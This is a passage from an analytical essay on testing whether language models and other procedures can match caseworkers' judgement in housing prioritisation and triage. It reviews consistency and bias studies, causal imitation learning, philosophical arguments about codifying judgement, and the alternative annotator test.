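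Agreement between runs also depends on how many pairs each run covers. In a simulation with 30 items and a coefficient of about 0.86, tau rose from roughly 0.55 when each run used 20% of the pairs to 1 when each used all of them, while the coefficient stayed about the same on average. Pokharel and colleagues therefore suggest starting with about 30 cases and asking the model about all 435 pairs. If the coefficient is low, the model's choices contradict each other and asking about more pairs will not help. If it is high but the lists still differ between runs, the agency should ask about more pairs.

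### Much steadier rankings

The researchers applied both measures to the same St. Louis questionnaires and to 500 visits to a Boston emergency department. They used Llama 3 again, along with a different DeepSeek model and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each cell in the table gives the coefficient of consistency, then tau.

| Cases | Llama | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
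| Single adults | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.84, 0.85 | Second-highest coefficient, highest tau |
| Families | 0.87, 0.88 | 0.82, 0.88 | 0.79, 0.93 |
| Young people | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.85, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.92 |
| Emergency patients | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.90 | 0.82, 0.90 |

On all four sets of cases, Llama had the fewest circular triads and Qwen's lists agreed most between runs. But some of the differences are tiny. The tau values for emergency patients are all between 0.894 and 0.898.

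The improvement on the earlier study is much larger. In that study, the same Llama model produced two lists of single adults with a Spearman correlation of only 0.25. Its lists now agreed at 0.90 on Kendall's tau, which usually gives lower figures than Spearman's correlation for the same pair of lists. Both studies sampled about 40% of pairs, so a larger number of comparisons does not explain the change.

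The researchers had changed how they used the model. They repeatedly revised the prompts to make the answers more consistent. The final housing prompt defined the more vulnerable household as the one more likely to need services again within two years even if it got help now. It also asked for a short reason, which they found improved consistency. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to a low 0.1. An agency that tried a model once with a casual prompt could therefore conclude that it was hopeless at a task it can do quite consistently.

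Part of this steadiness is to be expected, because a model at a low temperature will nearly always give the same answer to the same text, whereas a caseworker who looks at a file again after three months has to think it through afresh. Rewording the case descriptions between runs would be a harder test. Even a tau of 0.88 leaves about 6% of pairs in the opposite order, or some 14,600 pairs of families in St. Louis. Some of those reversals could change which families get the available places.

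Pokharel and colleagues' evidence does not support their broader conclusion that language models' contradictions follow a different pattern from those in a standard statistical model of pairwise choices. In the standard model, most contradictions involve cases of similar priority, and contradictions make up a smaller share of all groups of three cases as the list grows. The language models' share stayed roughly constant. But the researchers varied the length of the list by drawing random subsets from one set of comparisons. Every group of three is equally likely to end up in a subset, so the expected share stays constant whatever causes the contradictions.

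A more important limit is that the 2026 study does not compare the new rankings with VI-SPDAT scores, nurses' triage levels or staff decisions. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot detect a model with a perfectly consistent bias; for example, a machine that ranked households by file number would score 1 on both measures.

The models also sometimes gave one household as their decision and then gave reasons for choosing the other. The researchers used a second language model to decide which answer to count. In such cases, a caseworker who relied on the explanation could reach the opposite decision from one who read only the answer.

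### Larger models and the question of blame

The models in both ranking studies were small, had no training for the task and are far behind the best models of late 2026. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) provides more recent evidence on larger models. It tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on invented requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, or divided $10,000 among them. Lukk varied the cause of each person's hardship and used names that suggested different races and genders.

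The cause of the hardship had a large effect on how the models divided the money. They gave people with an outside cause, such as a layoff after weak sales, an average of $469 more than people who had brought the problem on themselves, for example by quitting a job. People who had brought the problem on themselves got $691 more than those with a stigmatized cause, such as losing a job because of drinking. Among people with a stigmatized cause, those who had taken steps to change, such as starting treatment, got $795 more than those who had not.

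These preferences resemble the public's views in surveys about who deserves help, but they fit less well with how homeless services define need. The VI-SPDAT adds points for substance use, and a caseworker who puts vulnerability first would probably worry more about someone who is still drinking than about someone 30 days sober. The models gave less to the person who was still drinking. If they ranked housing applicants the same way, they would match public attitudes but depart from the caseworker's rule.

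The effect was generally stronger in the larger models. On Lukk's standardized measure, it was 1.30 for Opus 4.6 and 1.33 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.46 for the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. So a more capable model will not necessarily judge more like a caseworker. But the prompts did not tell the models whom to favor, and a clear instruction might have changed their choices. Lukk also did not give the same requests to people, so the study cannot show how closely the models match any particular group of human judges.

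The way Lukk asked the question affected the results too. When rating requests one at a time, the models slightly favored Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants over white ones. When ranking requests side by side, they placed Asian applicants slightly lower than white ones. When requests differed only in names suggesting different races, most models nearly always split the money equally. When the stories differed as well, equal splits became rare and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. An agency that tested a model only on identical cases with different names could therefore miss a bias that appears in ordinary use.

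### Models trained on nurses' decisions

Emergency departments also decide who comes first, and they keep large records of their decisions. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned, or further trained, a 12-billion-parameter model on triage records from Bordeaux University Hospital. They then tested it on 72,444 other visits.

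The model's urgency levels agreed with the recorded ones at a weighted kappa of 0.72. This version of kappa counts being two levels off four times as much as being one level off. An older method without a language model reached 0.50. The model's score falls within the range of 0.61 to 0.81 that Guerra-Adames and colleagues cite for agreement between human experts.

This is much better evidence of matching decisions than the St. Louis rankings. But the human figures come from other studies and other triage systems, so the comparison is rough. The model also read notes from the triage assessment. If a nurse had already decided that a patient was urgent, the wording of the notes may have reflected that, and a model could learn to recover the decision from the wording without assessing the patient as the nurse did.

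To look for bias, Guerra-Adames and colleagues changed the patient's sex in each record and kept the rest of the medical content the same. The predicted urgency level changed in 8.4% of the Bordeaux cases and 28% of cases from a US hospital. Most of the changes cancelled out, leaving the female version of a case about 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get a less urgent level in Bordeaux, and 2.2 points more likely in the US data. An agency that wants the model's reasons to match a caseworker's would want to know both figures, because the small average gap doesn't show how often the edit changed an individual patient's level.

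Triage nurses, like caseworkers, often learn the facts gradually. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models on triage conversations and found that they fixed on the patient's main complaint and did not properly take in other evidence. The same weakness could be serious in a housing interview, where a client may hold back important facts, as Debra Gatlin's did until she had put him at ease.

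### Related tasks, and what remains untested

Some studies test models on skills that a caseworker needs, but not on deciding who comes first. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) has models search UK police logs for signs of problems such as homelessness. A model picks out up to two quotations, then grades how strongly they suggest that someone is currently homeless. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) tested models on records from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models could help trace themes through a case but could not correctly identify which notes concerned the family's goals, especially in more complex cases.

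Organ transplantation is closer to housing, because there are fewer organs than patients who need them. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel and colleagues describe work by Murray and colleagues (2025) on kidneys and by Hasjim and colleagues (2024) on livers. Neither study compared a model's priorities with those of an established human system.

None of these studies gave the same housing cases to a leading model and to several experienced caseworkers working separately, and none fine-tuned a language model on housing placements. The St. Louis models received only questionnaire answers, so their ability to use case notes and conversations went untested. That ability is the main reason to expect more from a language model than from a formula. Confidentiality makes it harder to test, because agencies cannot casually send clients' records to an outside company. But an agency could run a downloadable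 model on its own secure system, or researchers could write realistic invented cases and give them to both caseworkers and the best available models.

### What caseworkers want from these tools

Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues (2024) interviewed social work professionals in the UK for *Reimagining AI in Social Work*. The professionals described bad experiences with earlier technology, and all were averse to systems that make decisions in social work. Practitioners in *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025) tried a generative tool on real case data. They were more open to help with documentation, assessment and supervision, but worried that the tool could weaken workers' skills or put clients at risk.

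People can hold both views, because a caseworker's decision involves many smaller tasks. *Automate, Assist, Avoid* (2026) asked caseworkers at a Finnish public institution to break down how they make decisions and consider where a language model could help. As the title suggests, a worker might be happy to automate one task, want help with another and keep the model away from a third. According to the study, the process also varies considerably between settings, so a division of work that suits a benefits office may not suit a homeless shelter.

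One such task is deciding what to ask next. Magesh, Martin and colleagues built a tool for staff who decide unemployment claims in Colorado (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026). One fine-tuned model suggests topics to follow up, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. A second drafts questions for the worker or the employer, which the staff member edits. The tool does not decide claims or rank claimants.

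In a randomized trial on past cases, Magesh and colleagues compared staff who used the tool with staff who did not. Staff rated the tool highly, and the questions were substantially better than those in the historical records. But staff without the tool did just as well, and just as quickly. Had the researchers compared the tool only with the historical records, they would have credited it with an improvement that staff also achieved without it. The tool may have made different workers' questions more alike.

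## Is there something in contextual judgement that no procedure can capture?

A caseworker who doubts that a machine could do her job may mean that it lacks information, because she met the client and the machine has only a form. Or she may mean that nobody could turn her judgement into a procedure, however much information the machine had. People often confuse these two objections, but better records would address only the first.

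### A fear that nobody wrote down

In imitation learning, a machine learns a task from records of an expert doing it. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, studied what happens when the expert could see something the machine cannot. Their main example is a machine that learns to drive from drone films of a highway. The films show each car's speed and position, but not the tail light of the car in front, which drivers also react to. In a simplified version with only yes-or-no facts, the drivers always choose correctly, but a machine that accelerates exactly as often as they did at each speed and position is right only half the time.

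The same thing can happen in housing. Suppose an agency has some flats near its shelter and others in the next town. A hundred applicants give the same answers on their forms. In the interview, 30 of them tell the caseworker they are afraid a former partner will find them, and she does not write it down. These 30 will be safe only in the next town. The other 70 work near the shelter, and if they moved away they would soon lose their jobs and then their flats. She places the 30 in the next town and the 70 near the shelter, and all 100 placements last.

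A machine learns from records in which 30 of 100 identical forms led to a flat in the next town. It can match that proportion by sending a random 30% of such applicants there, or it can always give the more common answer. The table shows how many placements would last on average.

| | Caseworker | Machine that copies the proportions | Machine that always chooses nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened applicants (30) | 30 | 9 | 0 |
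| Other applicants (70) | 70 | 49 | 70 |
| Total | 100 | 58 | 70 |

The machine that copies the proportions fills about as many flats in each town as the caseworker did, so a manager who checked only the totals would notice nothing wrong. The machine that always chooses a nearby flat agrees with her on 70% of cases, but it leaves every frightened applicant within reach of the person they fear.

### When a machine can still match the results

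Zhang and colleagues prove that copying works if the machine has all the information the expert's decision depended on. In the example, the agency could add a question about safety to the form. If the caseworker always recorded the answer and decided from it, the machine could place all 100 people correctly.

To match the expert's results, the machine needs a set of visible facts such that, among people who share them, nothing hidden connects the expert's choice with the outcome, apart from any effect of the choice itself. Zhang and colleagues call this condition the π-backdoor criterion, where π stands for the machine's policy. They prove that if no set of visible facts meets it, knowing what influences what is not enough to guarantee that any policy will match the expert's results.

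A hidden fact that affects the choice but not the outcome is therefore harmless. Suppose the former partners have all moved abroad, though the applicants do not know it. Whether or not the applicant is afraid, 90% of nearby placements last and 80% of those in the next town. The caseworker still places the 30 frightened people in the next town and the other 70 nearby, and 87 placements last on average (24 + 63). A machine that chooses 30 people at random for the next town also averages 87.

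The machine matches the caseworker's results by moving mostly different people, though, and many of the frightened applicants spend the year living in fear. If the agency also cares about that, the fear affects the outcome again and the machine no longer matches the caseworker. So whether missing information matters depends partly on which results the agency counts. Matching here also refers to the overall spread of results, which can hide large differences in who gets them.

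Giving the machine more facts can make it worse. Suppose the agency records how often each applicant phones. Frightened people phone more, but so do people without a car, because they cannot easily visit the office. The caseworker's choices did not depend on whether applicants had cars. A machine that treats frequent calls as a sign of fear will send more people without cars to the next town, where they may be unable to get to work. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of error in a driving simulation. With the right input, the gap between the machine's results and the drivers' was about 0.002, where 0 is a perfect match. Adding the braking of a car in the next lane as an input raised the gap to 0.29.

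Sometimes a machine can match the expert's results without copying the expert's choices. It needs a recorded stand-in for the final outcome, such as a safety check after three months, and the records must show how each choice changes that stand-in. In one of Zhang and colleagues' artificial examples, an expert who varies the choice and a machine that always makes the same choice both succeed 82% of the time.

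*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates facts that only the expert saw from disturbances that neither the expert nor the machine saw. Its method uses the history of earlier steps to learn a good policy, and it did better than earlier methods on tasks that included simulated robot control. Robots produce long histories of closely spaced actions, but a housing file may contain only one placement, so the method would have much less data to use.

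### Would case notes be enough?

If the caseworker had written "afraid her former partner will find her," a language model could read it. But workers may deliberately leave out a fear like this if other agencies can read the file. A worker might write only "prefers the next town", and use the same words for someone who likes the sea. A note the worker writes after choosing the flat has the same drawback as the waiting times in the St. Louis records, because it does not exist until somebody has made the choice.

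A recording of the interview would contain more, but still only the answers to questions the worker thought to ask. A good worker may ask about safety because the client paused or glanced at the door. A machine that read transcripts would depend on the worker having noticed such cues. A machine that conducted the interview would have to detect them itself, and clients might tell it more or less than they tell a worker.

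The records cannot show whether something important is still missing. The hundred forms would look the same if the caseworker had ignored the applicants and sent 30 away at random. Zhang and colleagues' conditions start from a diagram of what influences what, which someone who knows the work has to draw. An agency could begin by asking its caseworkers, soon after each decision, which facts they relied on that are not in the file. It could then measure whether those facts were related to what happened next, as the term C in the lens model does.

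### The case against codifying judgement

Now suppose the machine has everything the caseworker had. The best-known argument that rules would still fall short comes from the philosopher John McDowell. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), he argues that a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, which he compares to perception. This sensitivity has to cover more than other people's feelings, because a kind person must also be able to tell when what matters is someone's right to something, even though respecting it will upset somebody else.

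McDowell thinks no code could replace this sensitivity, because cases would turn up in which applying the rules seemed wrong, "however subtle and thoughtful one was in drawing up the code". He also thinks one consideration can silence another, so that a good judge stops counting the second as a reason at all rather than adding it to the total. A caseworker who hears about a violent former partner might no longer treat a short walk to work as any reason to choose the nearby flat, whereas the walk would still earn points in a points formula.

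A caseworker's judgement also depends on which fact stands out to them. Two workers could know the same things about Peter, the invented applicant who reports no risks, but only one might see his mother's recent death as the important fact. According to McDowell, the other worker could not work this out from any ranking of concerns drawn up in advance.

McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to answer the objection that people must be following some rule, even if they cannot state it. Someone learning to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008 and insists that this is the same thing as before. Everything they wrote up to 1000 fits both our rule and theirs. No finite set of examples can settle how a learner will go on. McDowell says that people still continue in the same way because they share a human nature and a way of life, including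 a sense of what is similar to what. This shared background is why a pupil who sees a few examples of kindness, with some talk about why each was kind, can recognize kindness in new situations.

### Facts that change sides

Another argument comes from Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of moral particularism, the view that morality does not depend on general principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Dancy argues that a fact which is a reason for doing something in one case may be a reason against it in another, or no reason at all. For example, we usually have a reason to make a remark if it would be funny, but if it would also hurt someone, the humour may count for nothing or may make the remark worse.

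Having a sister nearby could work the same way in housing. It usually suggests less need, because she might offer a sofa. If her husband is the man the applicant is afraid of, it suggests more need. If he has since gone to prison for ten years, the applicant may be able to stay with her after all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* notes that exceptions to exceptions are not unusual.

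This is a strong argument against a points formula, which gives a sister the same number of points every time, but a weaker one against procedures in general. The example above is itself a set of conditions that a programmer could write down, and a decision tree could learn them from enough cases. The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply to Dancy in this way, arguing that even if reasons depend on context, the ways in which context changes them could still follow rules. Immanuel Kant, for example, arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favor of an action only when the action is otherwise permissible. That is a principle, although it lets the same fact matter in one case and not in another.

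Dancy responds that any true principles in such a world would be "cosmic accidents". That may trouble a philosopher looking for the foundations of morality, but a housing agency could manage with an accidental rule as long as it kept working for the people who apply.

The particularist also has to explain how reasons combine. The philosopher Selim Berker argues that if no finite formula leads from the reasons in a case to the verdict, it becomes unclear what it means for a fact to "count in favor" of anything. A caseworker who says that the sister counted for the applicant today and against a similar applicant yesterday should be able to point to a difference between the two cases, because otherwise her supervisor can't tell whether she is being perceptive or arbitrary.

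### What people can learn must have a pattern

The most direct reply to particularism comes from Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), they describe how a moral judgement changes as we learn more facts. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it was wrong. We learn that breaking it saved a life, and think it was right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and think it was wrong after all. A particularist could use the same example, but Jackson, Pettit and Smith think there must be a pattern in how the facts lead to the judgements.

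Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out their argument and criticizes it:

1. People are finite and learn a concept such as "wrong" from a limited number of examples.
2. They can then apply it correctly to new cases.
3. The best explanation is that the cases have something in common, and that people have picked it up.

The common element can be complicated. Wittgenstein pointed out that games seem to share no single feature. But if some games involved competition, others luck and the rest make-believe, they would all still share the property of involving at least one of the three. Need might be similar. One person may be in need because of illness, another because of danger and a third because of helplessness.

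Tsu replies, borrowing a point from the philosopher Jay Garfield, that if a pattern is simple enough for people to learn, somebody should have written it down by now, and nobody has produced a convincing one even for games. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can say that people may learn a pattern without being able to state it, but then they have to explain how people learn something so complicated. Tsu also draws on prototype theory, which holds that people classify things by their similarity to typical examples, without needing a feature common to all of them.

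Particularists can also deny that the pattern exists at the level of plain description. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, use the example of tin openers. All tin openers are physical objects, but we group them by their purpose rather than by any physical property. Need could be like this. A spoiled bottle of insulin and a mother's death have little in common apart from what each will do to a person's life.

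These arguments were mostly about whether anyone could state principles, but a trained neural network doesn't need stated principles. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's answers fit the examples, and nobody has to write down what tin openers, games or needy people have in common. A computer can also compare a new case with typical ones. Garfield's point and prototype theory may therefore both be correct without giving any reason to think that a machine could not learn the judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about perception. A fluent speaker just "sees" that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar may well follow rules.

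McDowell's argument is compatible with a machine that judges well. He objects to explaining good judgement by a hidden mental grasp of a universal principle, but he allows that there could be a good scientific explanation in terms of the body. If a brain can produce good judgement without containing a code of conduct, a particularist needs a further argument to show that a computer could not.

The example of adding 2 remains a serious problem for anyone who trusts a trained network, because countless patterns fit any finite set of past cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument, if it works, shows that caseworkers have picked up some pattern, but not that a machine trained on their decisions has picked up the same one. The machine might agree with them on ten thousand ordinary applicants and then diverge on Peter, like the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000. According to McDowell, people don't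 diverge in this way because they share a way of life. A language model has read a great deal about that way of life, which may give it some of the same sense of which things are similar, but we would have to test it on unusual cases to find out how much.

The particularist has a harder time explaining why any finite person should succeed with such cases. If there is no pattern, a caseworker's thirty years of experience should not help her with the next applicant. If experience does help, the cases must resemble one another in some way she can detect, and the particularist has to explain why only a human could detect it. *Virtues and rules* argues that every reason is also a rule, since anyone in exactly the same circumstances would have the same reason, and that the two sides differ only over how fine-grained the rules are. That difference matters to a housing agency because rules so detailed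 that each fits only one applicant would not help it with the next.

### How people reason about kidneys

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, studied how people's reasoning differs from the models researchers fit to it. They interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a donated kidney. Each participant discussed which facts should matter, then chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained the choices. The patients' profiles gave the years of life they would gain, dependents, obesity, expected working hours, time on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

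Many studies model such choices with a weighted sum. It assumes that each extra unit of a fact always adds the same amount, whatever the other facts are. The participants often reasoned differently:

- Half of them used thresholds or otherwise did not count each unit equally. One said that having dependents mattered but that having two instead of one did not, because a child's loss of a parent is enormous either way.
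- For some, the importance of one fact depended on another. Two participants cared about dependents only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were similar in other ways.
- Some went by a single fact. One participant looked first at years of life and considered dependents only if the years were close.

A weighted sum can fail to match a person's judgement if that person applies a threshold. Suppose a model gives 1 point for each dependent and 0.1 for each year of life gained. A patient with two dependents and 10 years to gain gets 3 points, and one with one dependent and 15 years to gain gets 2.5, so the model ranks the first higher. Someone who cares only whether a patient has any dependents would see no difference between the two in that respect, and might well choose the second, who would gain five more years.

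The same fact also mattered to participants for different reasons. Some thought a long wait showed urgency, some that it showed how long the patient had suffered, and some that fairness required serving people in order. Their choices may agree for many patients but would differ for someone who had waited a long time in fairly good health.

Most participants said that giving weights to the facts was a good description of what they did, although they couldn't say what the weights were. As with the psychologist whom Hoffman studied, such accounts may not reveal how people decide. Each interview also covered only three choices, and the participants were not doctors or caseworkers.

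In a follow-up, *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) tested whether better descriptions of people's reasoning lead to better predictions. They fitted a separate model to each of 55 people's kidney choices. Each model first transforms each fact about a patient, for example by treating any number of dependents alike, and then compares the patients. They tested these models against logistic regression, which uses a plain weighted sum, on choices they had left out of the fitting.

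| Average accuracy | 15 people, first study | 40 people, second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with transformed facts | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

With the real participants, the two methods were almost equally accurate but could describe the same person quite differently. In the new model of one participant, years of life mattered only when the patient had no dependents, and the first dependent mattered far more than the second. Logistic regression missed both patterns, yet its accuracy was only slightly lower (0.76 against 0.78). A test of matching decisions would barely separate the two models, although only one of them shows when a fact matters. Logistic regression fell further behind with the simulated people, who followed rules that the researchers had written, including thresholds.

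A computer can easily handle thresholds, conditions and tie-breakers, as Cousins and colleagues' model does, so none of this rules out capturing human reasoning in a procedure. The interviews are better evidence against one popular kind of model than against all models.

Changes of mind are harder to deal with. Four of the 20 participants changed their opinion about whether a fact mattered while they were talking about it. One had said that working hours should not count, then began using them as a sign of how well the patient would live after the transplant. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and some wanted more information. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people were partly forming their preferences during the interview. A model fitted to the earlier answers would have reproduced an opinion that the person no longer held. To match such a person, a machine's judgement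 would have to change in response to the same considerations, and it has little chance of learning to do that from a list of past choices.

### What an applicant may be owed

Some objections would remain even if a machine gave exactly the answers a good caseworker would give. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who created the chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers should not do certain tasks, whether or not they can. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), distinguished "reckoning", the calculation that computers do well, from "judgment", which requires a commitment to the world and to getting it right. On this view, a machine could rank Maria first even though it doesn't matter to the machine whether she exists.

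Smith's distinction could make a practical difference when a file is wrong. Someone who cares about Maria herself has a reason to doubt a written report that she is well. But a machine could also learn to look for contradictions in a file, and a tired caseworker may not look for them. Weizenbaum's claim is about what people ought to do, so no measure of agreement between machines and caseworkers could refute it.

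A version of this objection also appears in law. Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalizing from them. Geddes (2022) similarly argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive algorithms draw their authority from patterns in whole populations, while the law has traditionally relied on careful evaluation of the individual.

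A predictive model fails this standard because it scores Peter by what happened to people whose records resemble his. Caseworkers may not meet it either, since Zacka's case managers also judged new clients by comparing them with familiar ones. Rationing also requires comparison, because an agency with one flat and forty applicants cannot decide who gets the flat by looking at each applicant separately.

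A more modest version of individual justice requires that applicants be able to raise facts the procedure did not anticipate, and be heard by someone with the power to act on them. A service could offer this and still use a score to make its first list. It would have to offer the same hearing to people without a caseworker to speak for them, or the hearing would mainly help applicants who already had an advocate.

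## How should a machine be tested against human judgement?

Most of the comparisons so far relied on records kept for another purpose. The St. Louis placements, for example, reflected vacancies and admission rules as well as caseworkers' judgement. An agency can avoid many of these problems by building its own imitation test, meaning any evaluation that scores a machine by how closely its answers match people's. Suppose a county wants to test a machine that would help decide which applicants get priority for housing.

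### Building the test

The county has to decide first which claim it wants to test, because each claim needs different files. Ordinary files are enough to test whether the machine makes the same decisions as caseworkers. Testing whether it decides for the same reasons requires pairs of files that differ in one fact. To test whether it is as competent as caseworkers, the county needs unusual files and caseworkers it has good grounds to call competent.

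A random sample of recent applicants shows how the machine does on typical cases, but it may include nobody like Peter, whose mother has just died and who truthfully reports no risks. The county should therefore add unusual files on purpose and report their results separately. It needs a fair number of them, because if the machine badly misjudges one unusual applicant in 20, a set of 14 such files will contain no bad misjudgement about half the time (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). With 50 files, the chance of missing the problem falls to about 8%. Somebody who does not know how the machine works should choose the files, so that nobody picks cases it handles well.

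The caseworkers and the machine then get the same file and the same instructions, including the county's definition of need. The file must leave out anything staff wrote after the original decision. Caseworkers normally meet applicants, so judging from a file alone differs from their usual work. The county can check how much this matters by also asking the worker who met each applicant for a judgement. If people who only read the files often disagree with that worker but agree more with each other, the files probably leave out something important. Good results on files would then be little evidence that the machine can match caseworkers who interview applicants.

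At least three caseworkers should judge each file without seeing one another's answers or the machine's. They should judge some files again a few months later, as the workers in the Dutch child welfare study did, so that the county can tell a worker's inconsistency from disagreement between workers. With 200 files, three workers and 15 minutes a file, this takes 150 hours, and repeating 40 of the files adds 30. If the machine is a language model, it makes sense to check its consistency within and between runs before the caseworkers start, as Pokharel and colleagues did.

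The county should also write down the pass mark, the measure, the version of the machine and the exact prompt before anyone sees the results. If a vendor tries ten useless versions, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

Finally, the files should come from later months than those used to build the machine, and some should come from another place. A machine fitted to one winter's decisions may have learned which programs had room that winter. The later files need fresh human judgements made under the current priorities.

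### The ceiling set by human disagreement

Even a perfect machine will not fully agree with caseworkers who disagree with each other. A worker's score for a household can be split into the underlying judgement, which is the average score that a very large number of similar workers would give, and that worker's departure from the average. A reliability of 0.49 means that the underlying judgement accounts for 49% of the variance in the scores and the departures account for 51%.

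If the scores are scaled to have a variance of 1, the underlying judgement has a variance of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 0.7. Its covariance with the worker's scores is also 0.49, because the departures are unrelated to it. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so here it is 0.49 / (0.7 × 1), or 0.7. In general, the ceiling is the square root of the reliability.

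A machine that predicted the underlying judgement perfectly would therefore correlate with one worker's scores at only 0.7, and a manager who had set the pass mark at 0.9 would reject it. Two workers' scores correlate with each other at only 0.49, because each worker departs from the underlying judgement in their own way. So a machine whose predictions correlate with a caseworker's scores at 0.55 predicts those scores better than another caseworker does.

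It is fairer to test whether the machine agrees with a caseworker as closely as a colleague would than to require full agreement. Full agreement would require it to predict each worker's quirks and mistakes, which nobody expects of a new employee. But the colleague standard is too easy when caseworkers hardly agree with each other, because almost any machine will then match them as closely as they match one another.

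A machine can exceed the ceiling by learning one person's habits or memorizing the answers it is tested on. The judge of intelligence in Hoffman's study had a reliability of 0.88, which gives a ceiling of about 0.94, but the formula reached 0.95. One likely reason is that Hoffman fitted the formula to the same ratings he compared it with.

### Leaving out one worker at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned the colleague standard into a statistical test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They designed it for researchers who want a language model to replace the people ("annotators") who label texts or images, but it works the same way for caseworkers marking files. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 cases.

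1. Leave out one worker.
2. For each file, find the share of the remaining workers who gave the same answer as the machine, and the share who gave the same answer as the worker left out.
3. Give the machine a point if its share is at least as high as the worker's, and give the worker a point if theirs is at least as high as the machine's. Both get a point for a tie.
4. Average each side's points over all the files.
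5. Test whether the machine's average is higher than the worker's average minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper and quicker the machine is.
6. Do the same for every worker and count how many the machine "wins" against. It passes if it wins against at least half.

The test in step 5 uses t = (d − ε) / (s / √n). Here d is the worker's average minus the machine's, s is the standard deviation of the file-by-file differences, and n is the number of files. A strongly negative t is evidence that the machine is less than ε behind the worker.

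Suppose three caseworkers, Ana, Ben and Carla, and a machine each mark the same 100 files as a priority or not. On 64 files, all three caseworkers give the same answer as the machine. On 8, they agree with each other but not with the machine. On the other 28, one caseworker differs from the other two.

| Worker who differs | Machine sides with the other two | Machine sides with this worker |
|---|---|---|
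| Ana | 2 files | 2 files |
| Ben | 12 files | 3 files |
| Carla | 7 files | 2 files |

Leaving out Ana means comparing her answers and the machine's with those of Ben and Carla. The machine is closer to Ben and Carla on the 2 files where only Ana gives a different answer, and Ana is closer on the 8 files where only the machine does. They tie on all the other files, including those where Ben agrees with the machine and Carla agrees with Ana. The results below use an allowance of 0.10.

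| Left out | Machine closer | Worker closer | Tie | Machine's average | Worker's average | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 8 | 90 | 0.92 | 0.98 | −1.28 | 0.10 |
| Ben | 12 | 8 | 80 | 0.92 | 0.88 | −3.13 | 0.001 |
| Carla | 7 | 8 | 85 | 0.92 | 0.93 | −2.31 | 0.011 |

For Ana, d is 0.06 and s is 0.312, so t is (0.06 − 0.10) / (0.312 / 10), or −1.28. The p-value is the chance of getting a t this low or lower if the machine were really 0.10 behind her.

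Running three tests makes a lucky win more likely, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. Here it requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.009, the two smallest to be at most 0.018, or all three to be at most 0.027. The machine wins against Ben and Carla but not Ana, so its winning rate is 2/3 and it passes.

The machine can "win" against a caseworker even if it does slightly worse than she does. Carla was closer to her colleagues than the machine was on 8 files and further from them on 7, yet the machine wins against her because it was reliably less than 10 points behind. With an allowance of 0.05, it would win against nobody and fail. The size of the allowance mattered almost as much in Calderon and colleagues' own data, where nearly every model they checked failed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was below 0.05, and nearly every one passed when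 it was above 0.3.

As a rule of thumb, Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for casual online workers, partly because experts cost more. That may suit a researcher who both saves the money and suffers from the errors. In a housing office, the agency saves the money but the applicant suffers from the errors, so a caseworker's salary is a poor reason for a larger allowance. Calderon and colleagues also say that the consequences of mistakes can justify a different choice and that important decisions may call for a winning rate above one half. A cautious county might reject our machine because it lost to Ana, the most typical member of the panel.

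When one answer is much more common than the others, a machine can also pass by giving it almost every time. In one of the datasets, experts had given 89% of summaries the top score for consistency. A small model that also gave mostly top scores passed the test for consistency, while models that used the whole scale did badly. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always gave the top score would pass too. Similarly, a machine that refused every applicant could pass in a county with so few places that caseworkers refuse most people.

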